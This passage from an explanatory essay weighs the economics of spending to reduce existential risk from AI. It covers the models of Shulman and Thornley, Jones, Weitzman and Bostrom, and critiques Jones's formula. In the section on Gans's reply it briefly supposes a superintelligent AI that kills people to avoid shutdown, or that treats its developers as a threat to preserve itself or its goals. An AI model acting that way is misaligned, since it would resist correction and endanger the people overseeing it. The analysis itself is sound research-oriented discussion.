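so the package passes. About 80% of the years of life it saves would go to Americans already alive, and their share, $517 billion, also exceeds the cost.

Most of these inputs are deliberately cautious. The $7 million is the bottom of the Transportation Department's range for 2021, and 7% is the higher of the two discount rates that the White House's regulatory office told agencies to use. The benefits are over 20 times the cost with the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3% rate and a cut of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley think more realistic.

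The 0.1-point reduction has much less support. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours, which differ in whatever we are unsure about, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar. Under their cautious assumptions the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, which leaves some room for error unless the risk itself is tiny. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the forecasting tournament's figures instead of Ord's. The tournament's forecasts of total risk by 2030 were 0.85% for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity and 0.01% for extinction. The probability of a catastrophe that kills five billion people lies somewhere between the two. If it is close to the figure for extinction, no package could reduce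 it by 0.06 points.

For pandemics, Shulman and Thornley have a firmer argument. Covid cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, and a pandemic that bad happens roughly once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures cost, even if nothing worse than Covid ever happens.

AI has no such record, and it gets at most $10 billion of the package, about 3% of the money, although it accounts for more than half of the risk. The package could pass the test even if the AI research achieved nothing. On its own, the $10 billion would break even by lowering the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. Anyone who rejects a budget of $1 billion a year would have to think that the risk is very small or that the research is nearly useless.

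### Why not appeal to future generations?

Shulman and Thornley wrote for longtermists, people who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future. Many longtermists argue that extinction would be so terrible mainly because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley don't want governments to act on that argument, because it would justify almost any sacrifice today for a minuscule reduction in the risk. A government that accepted it might pay scientists large salaries to stop working on slightly dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It might cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures, and voters would soon remove it.

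Cost-benefit analysis limits how much citizens are asked to sacrifice, because it starts from what they would give up for their own safety. Shulman and Thornley also think it would protect the future almost as well as a longtermist policy would, because the best measures against extinction save many living people and further measures add less protection. In their hypothetical example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1%. Safer research halves the chance of an outbreak, and early detection halves the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Whichever measure is adopted first lowers the overall risk by half a percentage point, and the second lowers it by only a quarter of a point.

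Some measures would still fail the cost-benefit test, such as refuges where a few survivors could wait out a disaster and then rebuild. Shulman and Thornley would let longtermists try to persuade the public to support these. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for refuges on moral grounds, that would fund $1.65 billion of them annually. But Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to asking governments for no more than the public is willing to pay for, even in private and even after every cheap measure has been funded.

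A longtermist could fairly answer that caring about future people doesn't require extreme sacrifices, because there can be moral limits on what a government takes from living people. But that answer doesn't give a finance ministry a specific limit, and cost-benefit analysis does. The claim that voters would accept the result is weaker. A government that based taxes for preventing an unfamiliar disaster on wages in dangerous jobs might still lose the next election. Shulman and Thornley themselves expect little public enthusiasm until somebody makes the danger vivid.

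### Jones and the Covid comparison

Charles Jones begins *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) by comparing AI with Covid. Covid had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP as people stayed at home and businesses closed. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous over the next decade, so a comparable sacrifice might be reasonable.

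Jones didn't want to dwell on the comparison, and said there was little reason to think 4% was the right amount even for Covid. The 0.3% is also the toll after people took precautions, so it doesn't measure how much risk the 4% removed. And the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that people who stayed at home protected themselves more than they protected anyone else. A country that paid to prevent extinction would protect everybody.

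Jones relied more on the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over two decades, that comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. This is the value of removing the whole risk, which no available spending would do, so the right budget depends on how much of the risk each dollar removes.

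### The decision problem

In Jones's model, a typical person has an income *y* and spends *x* of it on reducing the risk, which leaves *c* = *y* − *x* to consume. The chance of extinction is *δ*(*x*), which falls as spending rises. If humanity survives, the person enjoys the rest of life, worth *V*, which a discount factor *β* reduces slightly because it comes later. The person chooses *x* to make this as large as possible:

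*u*(*y* − *x*) + [1 − *δ*(*x*)] × *β* × *V*

Here *u* is the satisfaction that comes from consumption. At the best level of spending, the last dollar does as much good through safety as it would have done through consumption. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition becomes

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01, the right-hand side is

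0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The United States should then spend at least 1.8% of GDP, or about $560 billion. An effectiveness of 0.01 means that if the country were already spending that much, another $5.6 billion would lower the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9999%. Jones calls this plausible but offers no measurement to support it.

### The full model

The rough figure treats effectiveness as fixed, although each extra dollar presumably achieves less than the one before. Jones therefore assumed a curve. If *n* is total spending, measured in years of GDP, his curve is equivalent to

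remaining risk = *δ*₀ × [(1 − *φ*) + *φ* × (1 − *ξ*)ⁿ]

where *δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the share of it that money could ever remove, and *ξ* is the fraction of that removable share which one full year of GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, and both *φ* and *ξ* are one half. Spending an entire year's GDP would then lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The danger arrives after ten years, and spending continues until then.

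With these inputs, the best budget in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year. Jones then changed one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
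| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Value of life of $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Some weight on a future population as large as today's | 29.5% | 0.56% |

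Every budget in the table is above 5% of GDP. Making the spending more effective lowers the best budget from 15.8% to 12.5%, because a smaller budget then removes most of the removable risk and further spending adds little further reduction.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, the effect of spending a year's GDP from 0% to 99%, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of runs, at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, and between the two in fewer than 2%. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%.

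These percentages describe the ranges Jones chose, not the odds that spending is worthwhile. He had no data to support treating a 90% effect as just as likely as a 10% effect.

One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's 2026 article for Stanford's business school. The baseline budget would be nearly $5 trillion. Jones presented the same simulation results in August 2025, and in the abstract of the chapter published from this work, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses a different economic model and also supports very large budgets. In some cases, it finds that people would prefer not to develop the technology at all.

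### When is the right budget zero?

In the model, people should spend nothing when even the first dollar costs more than it brings in. Let *W* be what a person would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, in years of GDP, and let *T* be the number of years until the danger arrives. Jones's condition for spending nothing is approximately

*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1

The value of life here is about 120 years of consumption rather than 180, because survivors will be ten years older by then and Jones discounts the future a little. At baseline, *W* is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6. The left-hand side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If money were a fifth as effective, the left-hand side would be 0.6, and the best budget would be zero even with a 1% risk.

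The same condition gives a break-even probability. Keeping everything else at baseline and setting the left-hand side to 1,

0.5 × 10 × (0.5 × *δ*₀ × 120) = 1

so 300 × *δ*₀ = 1 and *δ*₀ is about 0.33%. On Jones's formula, any risk of extinction above 0.33% over the decade justifies some spending. Multiplying *ξ* by *T* is a shortcut, and his exact formula puts the threshold at about 0.24%.

### Ten years of spending at the price of one

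The *T* in that condition looks like a mistake. Jones's formula counts the benefits of ten years of spending but subtracts only one year of lost consumption. Under the baseline plan, people would give up 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $134,000 each. In return, their risk of death would fall from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. By Jones's own *W*, removing all the removable risk is worth six-tenths of a year's GDP, so nobody should pay 1.58 years' GDP to remove two-thirds of it.

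If the cost of spending in all ten years is counted, *T* drops out of the condition for a zero budget, which becomes *ξ* × *W* < 1. At baseline *ξ* × *W* is 0.3, so the best budget is zero. The break-even risk rises tenfold, to about 3.3%, or 2.4% with the exact formula. In a rough recalculation of the simulation, the best budget is zero in more than four-fifths of runs, compared with a third in Jones's version. The 1.8% from the simpler calculation becomes the total for the decade, or about $56 billion a year.

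The corrected formula would still support spending about 8% of GDP a year if the risk over the decade were 5%. But at the 1% that Jones treats as a reasonable benchmark, his baseline assumptions don't support his conclusion. It would hold only under more optimistic assumptions about how much spending reduces the risk.

### What $100 billion would have to achieve

Jones describes spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP, as straightforward to justify, and he may be right. On his baseline curve, however, that sum would lower the risk of extinction by only about 0.0011 percentage points, saving about 3,800 American lives in expectation, worth $38 billion. To break even, it would have to lower the risk by about 0.003 percentage points, or one chance in 34,000.

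Shulman and Thornley's package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.014 percentage points for every $100 billion, nearly five times what is needed to justify the spending and about twelve times what Jones assumed. The two calculations make very different assumptions about how much spending reduces risk, so they don't confirm each other, although they are often cited together as if they did. Most of Shulman and Thornley's money goes to preventing pandemics, so an analyst can't simply apply their more optimistic figure to AI.

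In arguing for AI spending, they name plausible things to fund: alignment research, work on rules and institutions, and interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal workings produce its behavior and might help developers catch problems during training. They don't estimate how much risk any of these would remove. Jones ends his slides by asking which strategies would work, and mentions slowing down, investing in safety research, and concentrating on narrow AI for purposes such as medicine.

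In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised Jones for taking on an important question despite the lack of data. But Lashkari observed that the costs of fighting Covid were well defined, while it is less clear what an investment in AI safety consists of. Most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops, so an analyst can't easily separate safety spending from AI development.

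The effect of spending on risk is easier to estimate for asteroids than for AI. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path, which showed that the method worked. Chevalier, who also doubts that a value of life drawn from small personal risks fits the death of everyone, notes that the technology for reducing AI risk is much less well defined. A safety team can show that a technique makes today's models behave better on a test, but it is hard to infer from that how much the technique reduces the chance that a far more capable system causes extinction.

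### Could anyone spend $310 billion a year?

Citing a 2020 estimate, Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year. The package they propose would raise it to about $1 billion. Jones's figure of 1% of GDP is more than 300 times that, and about as much as all AI investment in the United States when Lashkari discussed the paper.

At $1 million per researcher, including computing power, $310 billion would employ 310,000 people, more than 15 times the number Grace and colleagues contacted for their survey of AI researchers. A government could train more researchers, but not within a year or two, and if the danger is a decade away, the delay would use up much of the time available. It could spend money faster on computing power. AI systems might also do some of the research, though someone would have to check their work, since the reliability of such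 systems is in question.

This argument is much stronger against spending hundreds of billions than against spending the first few billion, because early money can fund the most promising projects and people, leaving less promising ones for later. Someone can think the first billion would remove 0.001 points of risk without believing that 300 billion would remove 0.3 points.

### What if the money makes things worse?

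In Jones's model, safety spending can fail to reduce the risk from AI but can't increase it. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (more than a thousandfold), a forum post about Jones's paper, feared that a government spending $100 billion a year could leave the world in more danger than if it had spent nothing. The commenter pointed out that many people who work on AI risk already accuse one another of increasing it.

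Spending on safety could speed up AI development by making AI more useful. Training models on human feedback grew partly out of safety research, and it helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted. More useful products attract investment, which speeds up work on the next generation. Money for safety could also go to work that reassures regulators without making anything safer.

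Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a $100 billion programme has a 50% chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points, a 40% chance of doing nothing, and a 10% chance of speeding up AI enough to raise the risk by 0.02 points. The expected reduction is 0.005 − 0.002 = 0.003 points, which only just covers the cost. If the chance of backfiring were 25%, and the chance of doing nothing fell to 25%, the expected reduction would be zero. Putting a higher value on life wouldn't help then, and if the programme were expected to raise the risk, a higher value would make it look worse.

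Another commenter on the same post objected that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life in the developing world for about $5,000, one two-thousandth of the $10 million per life that Jones uses. Donors have good reason to compare AI safety with malaria nets, but the same comparison would rule out nearly every American road barrier and air filter. Jones asks what Americans should pay for their own protection, and a purchase can be worth its price to them without being the best way to save lives.

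### Who would pay?

In Jones's model, the typical person gets the full benefit of their own spending, but real countries and companies don't. Chevalier points out that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending. If rich countries paid for alignment research, others could use the results for free. If the United States restricted its own AI industry, countries that badly wanted the economic benefits might take more risks and cancel some of the gain in safety. She also observed in September 2025 that the US government was maintaining its asteroid defense budget while cutting its spending on AI risk.

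International cooperation would make more measures worthwhile, since the benefits go to everyone. Shulman and Thornley describe a $1 trillion measure that reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It would fail their cautious test for the United States alone but could pass if several countries shared the cost.

Companies face a similar problem. Gilson reports that Jones compares the race between AI labs to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A lab that slows down loses ground, and the danger remains if its rivals carry on. As one remedy, Jones suggests taxing the chips that train AI models and spending the revenue on safety research. The tax would slow development a little even if the research achieved nothing, so its benefits would depend less on the effectiveness of safety research, the most uncertain number in the calculation.

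### Gans's reply

After hearing Jones present the paper, the economist Joshua Gans wrote that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is worth too much.

Gans then used that value as a reason to worry less. In the story he had heard at the conference, a superintelligent AI kills people to stop them from shutting it down. Gans argues that people rarely destroy things they find so valuable, so as long as AI remains useful, they have no reason to threaten it and it has no reason to kill them. He worries more about malicious people using weaker systems.

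This argument answers one version of the danger. An AI might still harm people because they were using resources it wanted, even if they posed no threat to it. Companies also replace individual models all the time, however valuable AI is in general, so a system that wanted to preserve itself or its goals could still see its developers as a threat. And the argument covers only what humans would do to a useful AI, whose usefulness wouldn't protect people if it no longer needed them.

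Gans's claim about slowing down is a more serious problem for the budget calculations. If delay can remove much of the risk and research can't, the main sacrifice for safety is waiting longer for AI's benefits. Jones had weighed those benefits against extinction in a 2024 paper, but this one doesn't count the loss from delaying them, because it assumes AI arrives on schedule however much people spend.

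## Does a value drawn from small personal risks apply to the death of everyone?

Jones, Shulman and Thornley all estimate the value of protection from catastrophe from what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves. To apply those payments to the death of everyone, Jones has to assume that losing all of humanity is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier accepts that there is precedent for adding up lives this way, but she doubts that the total reflects what societies have been willing to pay to avoid extinction.

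### When the risk is large

Few people could pay $10 million, the value EPA places on a life, to escape certain death. At that rate, the whole American population would have to pay $3.4 quadrillion, or about 110 years of US GDP.

The gunpoint value is the most a person would pay to escape certain death. *Valuing Life as an Asset, as a Statistic, and at Gunpoint* (Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour, 2021) estimates it at $251,000, about a twentieth of the paper's $4.98 million estimate for the value of a statistical life (VSL). The gunpoint value is lower mostly because people would run out of money. Someone who gives up a few hundred dollars might only have to skip some restaurant meals, but giving up their last few thousand would leave them unable to pay for food and rent.

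A formula from *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, by the economists Martin and Pindyck (2020), shows how quickly this matters. They take a VSL of seven times what a person consumes in a lifetime, in line with the average of many studies. If a 1% cut in consumption raises the worth of an extra dollar by about 2%, a person facing a probability *p* of death would give up this share of lifetime consumption to remove it:

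7*p* ÷ (1 + 7*p*)

With their figure of $1.6 million for lifetime consumption, the VSL is $11.2 million and the payments are as follows.

| Risk removed | Payment at the VSL's rate | Payment allowing for limited income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $112 | $112 |
| 1% | $112,000 | $105,000 |
| 10% | $1.12 million | $660,000 |
| 50% | $5.6 million | $1.24 million |
| Certain death | $11.2 million | $1.4 million |

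At the 1% risk that Jones uses, the value of a statistical life (VSL) is only about 7% too high, and his model already accounts for people's limited income. But someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone and multiplies that probability by the VSL would overstate the value of eliminating the risk more than fourfold.

The effect that economists call "dead anyway" works in the opposite direction. People who will probably die soon have little use for their money, so they will pay more for a slightly better chance of survival. If money is worth nothing to the dead, a person in the same example would pay about $193,000 to cut a 50% risk to 49%, compared with $105,000 to cut a 1% risk to zero. With an ordinary danger, the wish to leave something to one's children weakens this effect. Extinction leaves no heirs, so people who expect it have even less reason to keep their savings.

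### Do many deaths at once count for more?

A worker faces the same personal risk from a 1% chance of dying in an accident as from a 1% chance of dying along with everyone else. Wage studies therefore can't show whether it matters that people die together. If everyone alive faced a separate 1% risk, about 83 million people would die, which is also the expected toll of a 1% risk of extinction.

An analyst who wants to treat these two cases differently can raise the number of deaths to some power before multiplying by the probability. With a power of 1, the cases are equally bad. With a power of 1.2, the 1% chance of extinction is about 2.5 times as bad as the near-certain loss of 83 million people, and with a power of 0.9 it is about 0.6 times as bad.

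A value drawn from small personal risks could be too low for extinction, which would leave no survivors to rebuild and would also end everything that later generations might have had. It could also be too high, because 83 million separate deaths would leave hundreds of millions of people grieving, and extinction would leave none.

Surveys of the public have had mixed results. *Equity and Public Risk* (1982) compared the certain death of one unknown person in a group with a separate risk of 1 in *N* for each of its *N* members. In a group of 1,000, separate risks would mean a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more people do. Most respondents leaned towards the certain death, which suggests that they wanted to avoid the worse outcomes even if that meant giving up the chance that everyone lives. But Rheinberger (2010) points out in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm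 of Mortality Risk Aversion* that many government agencies give extra weight to large accidents because they believe the public wants it, although nobody had shown that it does.

People's preferences about one or two deaths in a group are weak evidence for how to value the loss of eight billion people. Adding up the value of individual lives is a reasonable default, mainly because nobody has good evidence for any particular alternative.

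### What asteroid spending implies

Chevalier looked at what the US government has spent on defence against asteroids, a danger that could kill everyone. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of nearby asteroids 140 metres or more across by 2020, but at first it provided little money. Serious work on deflecting asteroids began in 2015. Chevalier's generous estimate of the total cost since then is $3 billion.

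She takes the yearly chance of an asteroid that could end civilization as 1 in 700,000, and of one that could destroy a city as 1 in 20,000. The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so she counts 2% of the city-killers. Together these give a risk of about 2.4 in a million per year. She guesses that the spending has halved it, which over ten years lowers the risk to each American by 1.2 in 100,000. The implied value of an American life is then

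$3 billion ÷ (0.000012 × 340 million) = about $0.75 million

or a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark.

The $0.75 million figure is much less reliable than it looks. Chevalier treats a city-killer that hits the United States as if it killed every American, and NASA's successful test in 2022 was on an asteroid of city-killing size, not one that could end civilization. If the programme halved only the danger from city-killers, and a strike on the United States would kill a million people, it would save five expected American lives over ten years, at $600 million each. Other changes would lower the figure, for instance from $0.75 million to $0.25 million if the protection lasted 30 years instead of ten. Chevalier mentions adjustments that would raise the implied value, but still thinks spending is probably low.

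### Why might governments spend so little?

If spending is too low, Chevalier sees several possible reasons. One is that people think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Some philosophers doubt that extinction is bad at all. But in a 2023 Pew survey, 60% of American adults said asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought the agency shouldn't do it. This makes indifference to extinction an unlikely explanation, though it doesn't show that people would pay $10 million per life, since it is easy to support a programme when a survey doesn't mention its cost.

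People may also misjudge small probabilities. Few voters could say whether a risk of 2.4 in a million justifies spending $300 million a year or $3 billion, and a politician who gets it wrong will almost certainly never be found out. Chevalier expects the problem to be worse for AI, because the probability is subjective and voters have no agreed figure to judge the budget against.

The third possibility is free-riding. Suppose a programme lowers the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. At $10 million a life, it is worth $340 billion to Americans and $10 billion to a country of ten million people. Each country benefits whether or not it contributes, so each would like the others to pay. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, by Chevalier's generous estimate, and most other countries spend almost nothing.

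But free-riding can't easily explain the $0.75 million, because that figure already excludes foreign lives. Even a selfish American government should have paid to protect its own citizens unless it expected somebody else to do it, and nobody else was. Free-riding does explain why the world as a whole spends so little. It should be a more serious obstacle for AI, since countries can profit from developing AI but not from leaving an asteroid on course. Countries have also found it easier to cooperate on asteroids. A European mission, with American scientists taking part, is on its way to study the asteroid NASA hit.

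Chevalier's evidence is better suited to predicting what governments will do about AI than to judging what they should do. The United States has also neglected some of the cheap life-saving measures that Tengs and colleagues studied, and that neglect doesn't show they weren't worth buying. The wages workers accept and the money Congress spends are both evidence of what people choose, but the wages are a better guide to what safety is worth because workers choose for themselves and can learn from other people's accidents. A legislature sets the asteroid budget with almost no feedback.

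### Why several catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

Even an accurate value for avoiding extinction would not be enough to decide whether to pay for a very expensive remedy. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that a society facing five catastrophes, each worth averting on its own, may do best to avert only three, and not necessarily the three with the highest ratio of benefit to cost.

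The paper's simplest example has two catastrophes, each of which will halve consumption at a future date unless people prevent it. Preventing one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date. If the other catastrophe remains a threat, people would give up as much as 40% to prevent one, so each passes the usual test. But they would give up at most 60% to prevent both. Once they have committed 40% to the first, the extra 20 points are a third of what they have left, which is less than the 35% that preventing the second would cost. On the paper's scale, welfare is −5 if people prevent neither, −4.73 if they prevent both, and −4.62 if they prevent just one, so preventing just one is best.

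Paying for the first remedy makes people poorer, so paying for the second hurts more. The threat of a second catastrophe also makes preventing the first more valuable, because a loss hurts more when people may become poor anyway. If there were only one catastrophe, they would pay just 33% to prevent it.

Dealing with the most worthwhile catastrophe first and then considering the next can also lead to the wrong choice. In another example, preventing the first of three catastrophes costs a third of consumption and is worth half, while preventing each of the other two costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths. The first is the best choice for someone who can prevent only one, but someone who can prevent more should prevent the other two and not the first.

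Martin and Pindyck also tried rough numbers for seven real threats: a deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. If people's dislike of large losses is moderate, their method favours preventing all of these except climate catastrophe and earthquakes. If it is much stronger, the method adds climate catastrophe and drops bioterrorism and storms. Some of the inputs are subjective guesses, so how easily the list changes is more important than which threats are on it.

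For AI, the importance of this result depends on how much is spent. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package costs about 0.13% of American GDP a year, which is too little to make people noticeably poorer, so the ordinary test works well enough. Jones's baseline budget is 15.8%, and a government that spent that much on AI would have good reason to reconsider whether it could afford its plans for pandemics and nuclear war. Many small programmes can together create the same problem. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, preventing each of many threats costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%, yet the best policy is to prevent only 17 of them.

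### Weitzman's dismal theorem

All these calculations assume that the expected loss is finite. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that it may not be. Besides climate change, the paper lists "runaway computer systems" among possible disasters.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that leaves people with a tenth of their present consumption, and smaller chances of disasters that leave them with a hundredth, a thousandth and so on. On a common assumption about how much people dislike poverty, each disaster is about ten times as harmful as the one before. If each is 20 times less likely than the one before, it adds half as much to the expected loss, and the total stays finite. If each is only five times less likely, it adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit.

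Weitzman argued that probabilities can fall even more slowly than this when people have to learn them from limited experience. If losses followed a bell curve of known width, extreme losses would be extremely rare. But people have to estimate the width from past events and allow for the possibility that the true width is greater. This makes the estimated probability of extreme losses much higher, however many past events they have seen. In theory, society should then be willing to give up almost everything to remove the danger, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem.

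To get a usable answer, he set a minimum level of consumption that counts as death, so that nothing worse can happen. The level depends on a number, here called *L*, which represents the value of civilization, or even of life on Earth, as a multiple of a year's consumption per person. In his example, people would give up this share of a year's consumption to remove a probability *p* of such a catastrophe:

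*Lp* ÷ (1 + *Lp*)

If *L* is 1,000 and the probability is 0.5%, they would give up 83%. If *L* is 100, roughly the ordinary value of a statistical life, they would give up 33%. Spreading the payments over 20 years makes them much easier to bear, at about 20% and 2.4% of consumption a year, but the choice of *L* then matters even more. Weitzman thought *L* should probably be well above 100 and admitted that nobody knew by how much.

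### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, thought the theorem had implausible consequences. Nordhaus (2010) imagines, in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, that the world could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. If the loss of all consumption is infinitely bad, people should pay even when the chance of a collision is 1 in 10²⁰, or far smaller. Societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive, so the loss can't be infinitely bad.

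He also pointed out that the theorem doesn't include any policies. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, then however bad they are, they shouldn't affect the choice between policies.

His other objection was that history doesn't show the probability of larger losses falling slowly enough to make the expected loss infinite. He looked at ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in 1.1% of cases, mostly because of wars and swings in commodity prices. Larger falls became rarer fast enough to keep the expected loss finite, unless people dislike poverty considerably more than economists usually assume. This is useful evidence about national disasters, but a ruined country can still trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them. A disaster that struck every country at once could be much worse, and the data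 include nothing like an AI system taking control.

Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of the criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agreed that nobody would pay everything they had. But analysts who remove the infinity have to choose where to cut off the worst outcomes, and that choice can change the answer enormously. He noted that Nordhaus used the same kind of formula for wellbeing in his own climate models, so those results could be just as fragile.

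Nordhaus is right that an infinite willingness to pay is not believable, and he agreed with Weitzman that extreme events can sometimes matter a great deal. The infinity is easier to avoid for human extinction than for climate change. Once an analyst has put a finite value on everyone's death, there are no larger losses of life to add, and the calculation is again a probability multiplied by a value. That value still depends on Weitzman's *L*. Jones's $10 million per life is equivalent to setting *L* at about 180, which means that civilization is worth only the lives of the people now in it.

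## Why can the same arithmetic favour taking a high risk?

Jones's spending model leaves out what AI might do for the people who survive it. If AI would cure diseases, slowing it down costs money and also means more people die of those diseases, so the calculation can favour taking a risk with everybody's life.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). It surprised many readers because his earlier work had done a lot to make human extinction a serious subject. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

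### Forty years or 1,400

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, only about 0.07% of people would die each year, and the average person would live another 1,400 years or so. Suppose that launching it now has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever *x* is below 97%. If success brought only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

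More generally, let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now gives people more quality-adjusted years than never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

If the 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would double to 67%.

Almost everyone's estimate of the danger is below the 97% limit. Soares's figures for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 69%, so by this test even Soares should want to launch. But the test gives each of the 1,400 years equal weight, though most of them are centuries away.

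The limit on acceptable risk is much lower if people discount future years. Suppose, in an example that is not in Bostrom's paper, that death rates are constant and people discount the future at 3% a year. The remaining years of a life are then worth 1 ÷ (death rate + discount rate). That is 1 ÷ (0.025 + 0.03), or about 18 years, without superintelligence, and 1 ÷ (0.0007 + 0.03), or about 33 years, with it. The limit falls from 97% to about 44%, and in the 60-year case from 33% to about 15%. Few people seem to care about their 900th year as much as about next year, so 44% is at least as good a guide to ordinary self-interest as 97%.

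### How long to wait

Developers could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom's second model compares the safety gained by waiting with the loss of the 2.5% of people who die of ordinary causes each year.

Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it by two percentage points. But the 2.5% who die in the meantime each lose an 80% chance of a very long life, which also comes to two points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, and the best delay is only eight months. If the risk is 50%, a year's wait removes five points and costs little more than one, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. If *r* is the rate at which the risk falls, it pays to wait until the risk is down to

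(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

This threshold is about 19% when the risk falls by 10% a year, whatever the initial risk. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the threshold rises to 69%. Waiting then reduces the risk so slowly that people facing a 50% chance of extinction should launch immediately.

Bostrom adds three complications in turn: a 3% discount rate, life that is twice as good after success, and extra years that are each worth less than the one before. Each column below keeps the changes from the columns before it.

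| Starting risk and yearly fall | Best delay, no discounting | 3% discount rate | Life twice as good | Extra years lose value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling 1% a year | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 50%, falling 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, falling 50% a year | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
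| 80%, falling 1% a year | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |

Discounting favours waiting here, because it reduces the value of the centuries of life that success would bring but hardly changes the weight given to dying soon. Assuming that life would be better after success favours hurrying. These assumptions matter most when safety research lowers the risk slowly. If research halves the risk every year, the best delay is between three and four years in all four versions. Nobody has measured how fast safety research lowers the risk, so we don't know which row applies.

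Even after the best delay, the risk at launch can be very high. In the last column, a starting risk of 50% is still 21% at launch if it falls by a tenth each year, and 48% if it falls by a hundredth.

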